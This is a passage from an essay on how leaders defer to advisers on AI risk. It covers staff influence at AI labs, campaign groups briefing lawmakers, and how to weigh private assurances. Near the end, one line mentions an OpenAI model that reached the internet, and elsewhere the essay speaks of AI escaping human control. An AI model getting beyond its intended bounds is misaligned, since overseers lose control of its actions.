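The timing of the announcement also leaves Amodei's motives unclear. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that it came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. New shareholders may dislike a delay, which would make the announcement more believable because it risked hurting Anthropic financially. But a reputation for caution may also be worth money.

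### Can technical staff move their leaders?

Brookings' *Researchers United*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that people pay too much attention to chief executives. Few people can make the best AI models more capable. An accomplished technologist once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, and some researchers were earning $5 million a year or more. A company that can't replace such people has a reason to listen to them. The investor concedes that leaders still control budgets, that an employee acting alone probably can't stop a release, and that others will take the place of those who resign.

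The staff revolt that restored Sam Altman as CEO of OpenAI shows that employees can overrule a board, but it is poor evidence that they can win a technical argument. The employees were defending a popular leader and their own jobs, and many stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares.

Amodei describes a quieter way for scarce staff to influence companies. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Their leaders can respond simply because they want to recruit people, without accepting the argument for the practice or deferring to anyone who does. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that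 candidates may praise a practice to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care.

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, imagines employees with much less influence. In his scenario, a company in a hurry employs ten people who are seriously worried about losing control of AI, but most of their colleagues aren't. The ten can do what they like only as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them. Their safety measures must use few resources and not make anyone else's work harder, or the company will reverse them. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power.

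Several readers thought even this was too hopeful. One, drawing on experience at Google, said there were "approximately zero" useful measures that made nobody's work harder. The same reader noted that ten people would be about 1% of a company with 1,000 researchers, and guessed they would get perhaps 0.3% of its computing power, because their work would seem less useful to the company than everyone else's. Other readers expected the ten to have trouble finding out what other teams were doing. These are all guesses about an imaginary company, but some of these readers had worked in large technology companies.

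The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Employees have power when the company would suffer if they left, and a company in a race suffers most from losing the people who make its models more capable. It can lose ten safety specialists without falling behind. Leaders are therefore likely to give more weight to warnings about risk when the people building the models share those concerns.

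In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. Two months later Amodei adopted the phrase and linked to the statement, although he didn't list it among the two things that had convinced him. The signatories included Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, so this was not only staff pressing their leaders. The signatures were also not all separate judgements about the risk. John Schulman, the chief scientist of another AI company, said he had signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, meaning that everyone would know that others saw the need too.

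OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers that autumn looks more like Shlegeris's scenario. The researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said that OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees may now be more reluctant to take a technical worry outside the company, where independent experts could check it.

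The balance of power between AI companies and their technical staff may also be shifting. The Brookings argument depends on companies needing scarce people, and Amodei's first concern was that AI is doing more of the work of building AI. One reader of Shlegeris's essay suggested that automation might eventually let a company run its most important project with a small trusted group, without telling everyone else. Those few people would have enormous influence over the company's leaders, and scientists outside the group might not know about things they would object to.

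## What does deference mean for people who try to influence AI decisions?

Leaders often judge a technical argument by who makes it, so an advocate with a good argument still has to decide who should hear it first. Some advocates try to convince the few people leaders already trust, expecting leaders to defer to them. Others spend months or years becoming trusted advisers themselves. Campaigners more often appeal directly to lawmakers and the public, hoping to persuade them on the merits.

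### Convincing the people leaders trust

The head of CeSIA, a French think tank that works on AI safety, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that nobody can reliably convince a president directly, because a president's view is roughly the average of the advisers' views. On this view, the people to convince are the hundred or so policymakers who set direction and the thousand or so staffers, think-tank researchers and journalists around them.

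DeGroot's averaging model supports this, but it also shows that timing matters. In the earlier example, the minister gives a weight of 0.8 to her staffer's view and 0.2 to her own, and the staffer gives 0.6 to expert A. The table shows how far the minister's estimate moves if an advocate raises one person's starting estimate by 10 points.

| Whom the advocate convinces | After one round of talk | After two rounds | In the long run |
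| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 0 points | 4.8 points | 6.7 points |
| The staffer | 8 points | 3.2 points | 1.1 points |
| The minister | 2 points | 0.4 points | 0 points |

Expert A reaches the minister only through the staffer, so the effect after two rounds is 0.8 × 0.6 × 10, or 4.8 points. An advocate facing a decision this week should talk to the staffer, and one with a year to spare should talk to expert A. Convincing the minister has little effect because she soon averages the new view away. (A minister who had really been persuaded might give the staffer less weight, which the model doesn't allow.)

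Buck Shlegeris thinks people who try to influence AI decisions benefit from talking to experts, who are harder to fool than non-specialists. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he compares "radicals", who campaign for costly restrictions on AI development, with "moderates" like himself, who ask AI companies for cheap safety measures. Radicals mostly address policymakers and members of the public who know little about AI, while Shlegeris mostly talks to company staff who know a lot. If he bluffs, they notice and think less of him. They can also attack a weak step in his argument, and he expects some of these conversations to change his mind. He thinks many radicals have become sloppy because their daily work puts little pressure on them to be accurate. But he doesn't claim that this makes moderates right about strategy, and he thinks working inside an AI company poses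 substantial risks to a person's judgement.

Yudkowsky replied that moderates had been badly wrong. He cited a forecast from Open Philanthropy's circle with a median date of 2050 for human-level AI, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at 5%. He thought people become moderates because agreeable beliefs let them fit in with colleagues at companies and foundations.

One reader answered that moderate strategies don't require moderate beliefs. A person can think AI will probably kill everyone and still spend their time asking for cheap safety measures. Another noted that some radicals have been very wrong too, so examples of mistaken moderates don't refute Shlegeris. Readers also corrected Yudkowsky's claim that Carlsmith gave only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. The figure referred to strong incentives to build a much more narrowly defined kind of system,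 and Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

That exchange supports Shlegeris's claim that a knowledgeable audience keeps people accurate. But the same readers couldn't agree on whether the forecasts had been unreasonable when they came out. An informed audience will catch errors that at least one member can see, but it may miss an assumption that all of them share, which is the kind of error Yudkowsky was worried about.

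Friendship could weaken the check further. Another critic argued that the better people know someone, the harder it is to see that person as doing harm, and that this is the main reason regulators end up siding with industry. Another person replied that moderates mostly deal with the companies' safety researchers, who generally aren't doing anything bad, and the critic agreed that this helped. But an adviser who likes a company's safety team may be slow to tell a minister that the team's work isn't good enough.

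### Becoming a trusted adviser

CeSIA also tries to become an adviser that leaders trust. Its co-founder used to bring urgent talking points to meetings and deliver them regardless of what the official wanted to discuss. Now the co-founder finds out what the official is working on that month, sends a short note about it and makes introductions, even if the subject isn't CeSIA's top priority. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to AI risk, and by then is ready to trust the answer. Only a handful of people in the French executive matter for AI policy, and they all know one another, so one clumsy meeting can hurt CeSIA's reputation among them.

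Outsiders can't see about 70% of CeSIA's work, such as private memos to one policymaker. One result they can check is a questionnaire for AI companies under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. CeSIA's co-founder says the organization made sure it included questions about whistleblower protection and when a risk becomes unreasonable.

Someone else who works on AI policy in France doubted that CeSIA had caused the bigger successes its co-founder listed, and the co-founder agreed that CeSIA had not been in most of the rooms where they happened. The critic also worried that nobody corrects bad private advice, because nobody else sees it. Advisers who want to protect their access also have a reason to stop raising unwelcome subjects, so they may end up holding back the cause they joined to help. The co-founder accepts that an adviser who never says what they believe risks becoming a sycophant.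 Similarly, in Davies's model, experts who could lose their jobs leave out important conditions.

According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, CeSIA removed the page about AI risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now regrets. Later, about ten organisations invited it to sign a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, but the joint submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, for fear that officials who disagreed would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then sent its own submission naming the risks.

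Even a frank adviser may receive more trust than they have earned. A helpful note on this month's problem shows that the adviser is competent and reliable, but it is little evidence of whether they can judge how likely humans are to lose control of AI. The adviser can also lose access to the leader at the next election.

### Going directly to lawmakers

The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It had no contacts in the UK Parliament when it began asking lawmakers for meetings in late 2024. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, reports that one in three of the lawmakers briefed had publicly supported the group's campaign statement by May 2025. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, puts the share at about 48.5% at a later date, and counts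 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, including 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

Lawmakers and their staff warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* of nearly believing them. More than 100 parliamentarians did sign, so organisations that keep quiet about extinction to protect their access may be overestimating the risk of mentioning it.

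These briefings depend heavily on deference, even though they look like direct persuasion. García Martínez found that lawmakers had little reason to believe a policy adviser who said AI could cause extinction, so she first showed them the 2023 statement about that risk and explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were. Lawmakers would scan the list of names, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates was on it. ControlAI's own statement begins with what these experts have said, so a lawmaker can sign it without judging the argument.

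Support also spread between colleagues. García Martínez reports that once 40 to 50 lawmakers had signed, those lawmakers began making introductions, and others joined more readily because people they trusted already had. This resembles the cue-taking that Zelizer found among officemates. But by then more constituents were also writing to their MPs, and problems such as deepfakes had made AI harder to ignore, so it's unclear how much of the growth in support was due to colleagues' influence.

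ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three full-time staff working on it. lgonza compared it with eight earlier British campaigns and found that only two matched that speed, both with more resources. The comparison comes from members of a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and those members disclose the conflict of interest. The conversion rate also covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, who may have been more open to the message than the rest.

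ControlAI has good evidence that briefings can lead lawmakers to take a public position, but much less evidence that this changes what ministers do. Over roughly the same period, the AI industry had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with UK ministers, while ControlAI had about one. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill banning superintelligence. The government said that the bill was not the right approach.

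The method also seems to work outside Britain. ControlAI's only staff member in Canada had briefed more than 135 lawmakers by November 2026, and more than 40 Canadian parliamentarians publicly supported ControlAI's statement, according to *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026). In the United States, ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff.

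Congressional offices lack some basic information. García Martínez quotes an advocate who visited at least five offices in December 2024 and found them very surprised that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Another official asked for material explaining what a data centre was. Staff can check such facts themselves, so they don't need to trust an advocate much to be persuaded. It is far harder for them to check whether superintelligence would escape human control, so the list of famous names matters much more on that question.

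### Should company researchers speak out?

Safety researchers at AI companies have more authority than most campaigners. In an online debate, an author who argues for a global halt urged researchers who want to end the race to superintelligence to say so whenever they speak in public, even in passing. Several elected officials had told the author that nobody at the companies was asking for an end to it. The author thought that if even a dozen respected people at one company spoke up, it could become easier for others to do so.

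A safety researcher at Google DeepMind preferred to make the case inside the company, for example in a widely shared memo. The researcher thought that staff who made public statements could lose their permission to talk to the media, and that senior managers could come to see safety staff as troublemakers just when they most needed to listen to them. The researcher also doubted that a few employees would add much to what Hinton had already said, but conceded that viewers of such interviews might misunderstand what the speaker believed.

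Someone who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind said they used to favour quiet influence, but had since concluded that very few people in these companies act on their own beliefs about what is risky to say, and that nearly everyone follows what others seem to think. If so, a few people who speak honestly could have a large effect, much as a single independent opinion can overturn an information cascade.

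A minister listening from outside has to decide how to interpret a researcher's silence. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular researcher wants a halt. If she assumes that a researcher who wants a halt would say so 80% of the time, silence should lower her estimate to 17%. But if company rules and career worries mean that such a researcher would speak up only 5% of the time, her estimate should fall only to about 49%. The DeepMind researcher similarly advised people to assume that nobody representing a large company is fully speaking their mind.

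### How much is a private assurance worth?

Advocates with good contacts often report that a ministry or company privately agrees with them. *Skepticism towards claims about the views of powerful institutions* (tlevin, 2025) gives several reasons to discount these reports. The people an advocate knows there probably agree with the advocate more than their colleagues do. They also have a reason to sound friendly, since advocates are less likely to obstruct an institution they think is on their side. And advocates find it easier to raise money and recruit staff if people believe their efforts are working, so they may convince themselves that a polite conversation went better than it did.

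Suppose there is a 30% chance that a ministry supports a new AI law. An advocate might report support 90% of the time if the ministry supports the law and 60% of the time if it doesn't. A report of support should then raise the estimate only to 39%. A report of opposition should lower it to about 10%, because advocates have less reason to report opposition falsely. tlevin also thinks claims of agreement should be discounted more than claims of disagreement, though claims of disagreement can be strategic too.

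Actions are better evidence of support than friendly words. García Martínez found that lawmakers almost never tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so she looked for signs such as whether they would support the campaign publicly or introduce her to a colleague. Shlegeris thinks moderates have an advantage here because they ask for specific things and can see whether anyone does them, though he admits that people have misled moderates too.

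### When is it fair to use a leader's trust?

Leaders have to trust someone, so advocates do nothing wrong merely by relying on that trust. To judge whether they are misusing it, advocates can ask if the leader would change her mind just as much if she knew how the advice had reached her.

Suppose an advocate briefs three of a minister's advisers, and each then presents the argument to her as their own. Nobody has lied to her, but the plan works because she counts one opinion three times. The head of CeSIA recommends repetition, and reports often ignoring a problem until an independent source also raises it. Giving weight to repetition is sensible if the sources are independent. An advocate who briefed all the advisers should ask them to say where they got the argument.

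Showing a lawmaker a list of famous signatories passes part of the test, because the lawmaker can see whose authority the advocate is using. But the list doesn't include eminent sceptics such as Yann LeCun. A lawmaker who knew about their doubts might be less impressed, so an honest advocate should mention them.

Advocates may also leave out their real reason for wanting something. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, recommends looking for policies that reduce AI risk and also serve a government's other aims, such as preparing for cyberattacks. She insists that these benefits be genuine and that advocates not "shoehorn in" safety policies under false pretences. A minister who adopts a policy to protect hospitals from hackers gets what she was promised if the policy really would do that, even if the advocate cares more about superintelligence. But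 if the advocate invented or exaggerated the benefit, she has been tricked, even if the policy turns out to be good. The joint submission that CeSIA refused to sign is a harder case, because its signatories asked officials to agree on unacceptable risks without naming any, so officials couldn't judge the main reason for the request.

An advocate who thinks everyone may die still has reasons to avoid even a little manipulation. The advocate may be wrong, and manipulation prevents the leader from discovering the mistake. It also teaches leaders to respond to techniques that better-funded lobbyists can use. One sceptical reader of an advocate's account argued that if fear can sway officials so easily, lobbyists offering rewards should be able to sway them further.

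García Martínez adds that honesty is practical, because lawmakers talk to one another and will notice if an advocate tells each party something different. She also advises advocates to say how certain they are and to admit when a question is outside their expertise. This helps a leader trust an advocate the right amount, provided the people who pass on the advice keep those qualifications.

### What leaders can do to make deference safer

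Leaders can't rely on every adviser to be this careful. Several practices should help, but the evidence for them comes mostly from mathematical models and laboratory experiments rather than from studies of ministers making real decisions.

When advisers disagree or have opposing interests, a leader should first get their views separately and in writing, so that the first speaker doesn't start an information cascade. But Krishna and Morgan's work on opposed advisers suggests that the leader gains more if each adviser can respond to the other. A leader can get both benefits if the advisers then exchange their written views and each writes a reply. This works well only if both advisers can see the same evidence, so a minister may have to require an AI company to show its test results to a critic.

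Leaders should also ask for predictions as probabilities, and score them. A common score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose two advisers each predict that ten events will happen, and eight of them do. An adviser who gave each event an 80% chance scores 0.16, while one who was certain every time scores 0.20. The score reveals overconfidence that a count of right answers would miss. It also counts only predictions made in advance. In the debate over Shlegeris's essay, one reader argued that people should give credit for a clear prediction made in advance, and none for saying later that the result had been obvious.

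The main weakness of this practice is that good records take a long time to build, and Huang's simulations suggest that leaders should not act on short ones. The AdviceAI experiment suggests that people may let a bad adviser influence them even when they know its record, so a leader should decide how much weight to give an adviser before hearing the advice.

The evidence for asking advisers for their reasons is more direct. In Graeber and colleagues' experiment, a reminder was enough to make people pass on a forecast's reliability just as well as its prediction. A leader who can't judge the reasons should still keep a record of them, so that staff can tell which conclusions to reconsider if an assumption fails, as OpenAI could when its model reached the internet. However, a leader who finds the reasons convincing may mistake that feeling for expertise.

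Dissent is most valuable when it's voluntary. An objection from an official who usually agrees with the adviser is strong evidence. But if the minister had ordered that official to argue against every recommendation, the objection alone wouldn't be evidence that the adviser was wrong, because she would have heard one either way. She would have to judge the argument itself, and might need another specialist to do that. A better method is to ask everyone for their own probability and the strongest reason they might be wrong. An official who privately puts the chance at 20% can then say so without volunteering to be the only critic.

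People will answer honestly only if they think it's safe. Written answers that go straight to the leader offer some protection, because the official's manager doesn't see them first.
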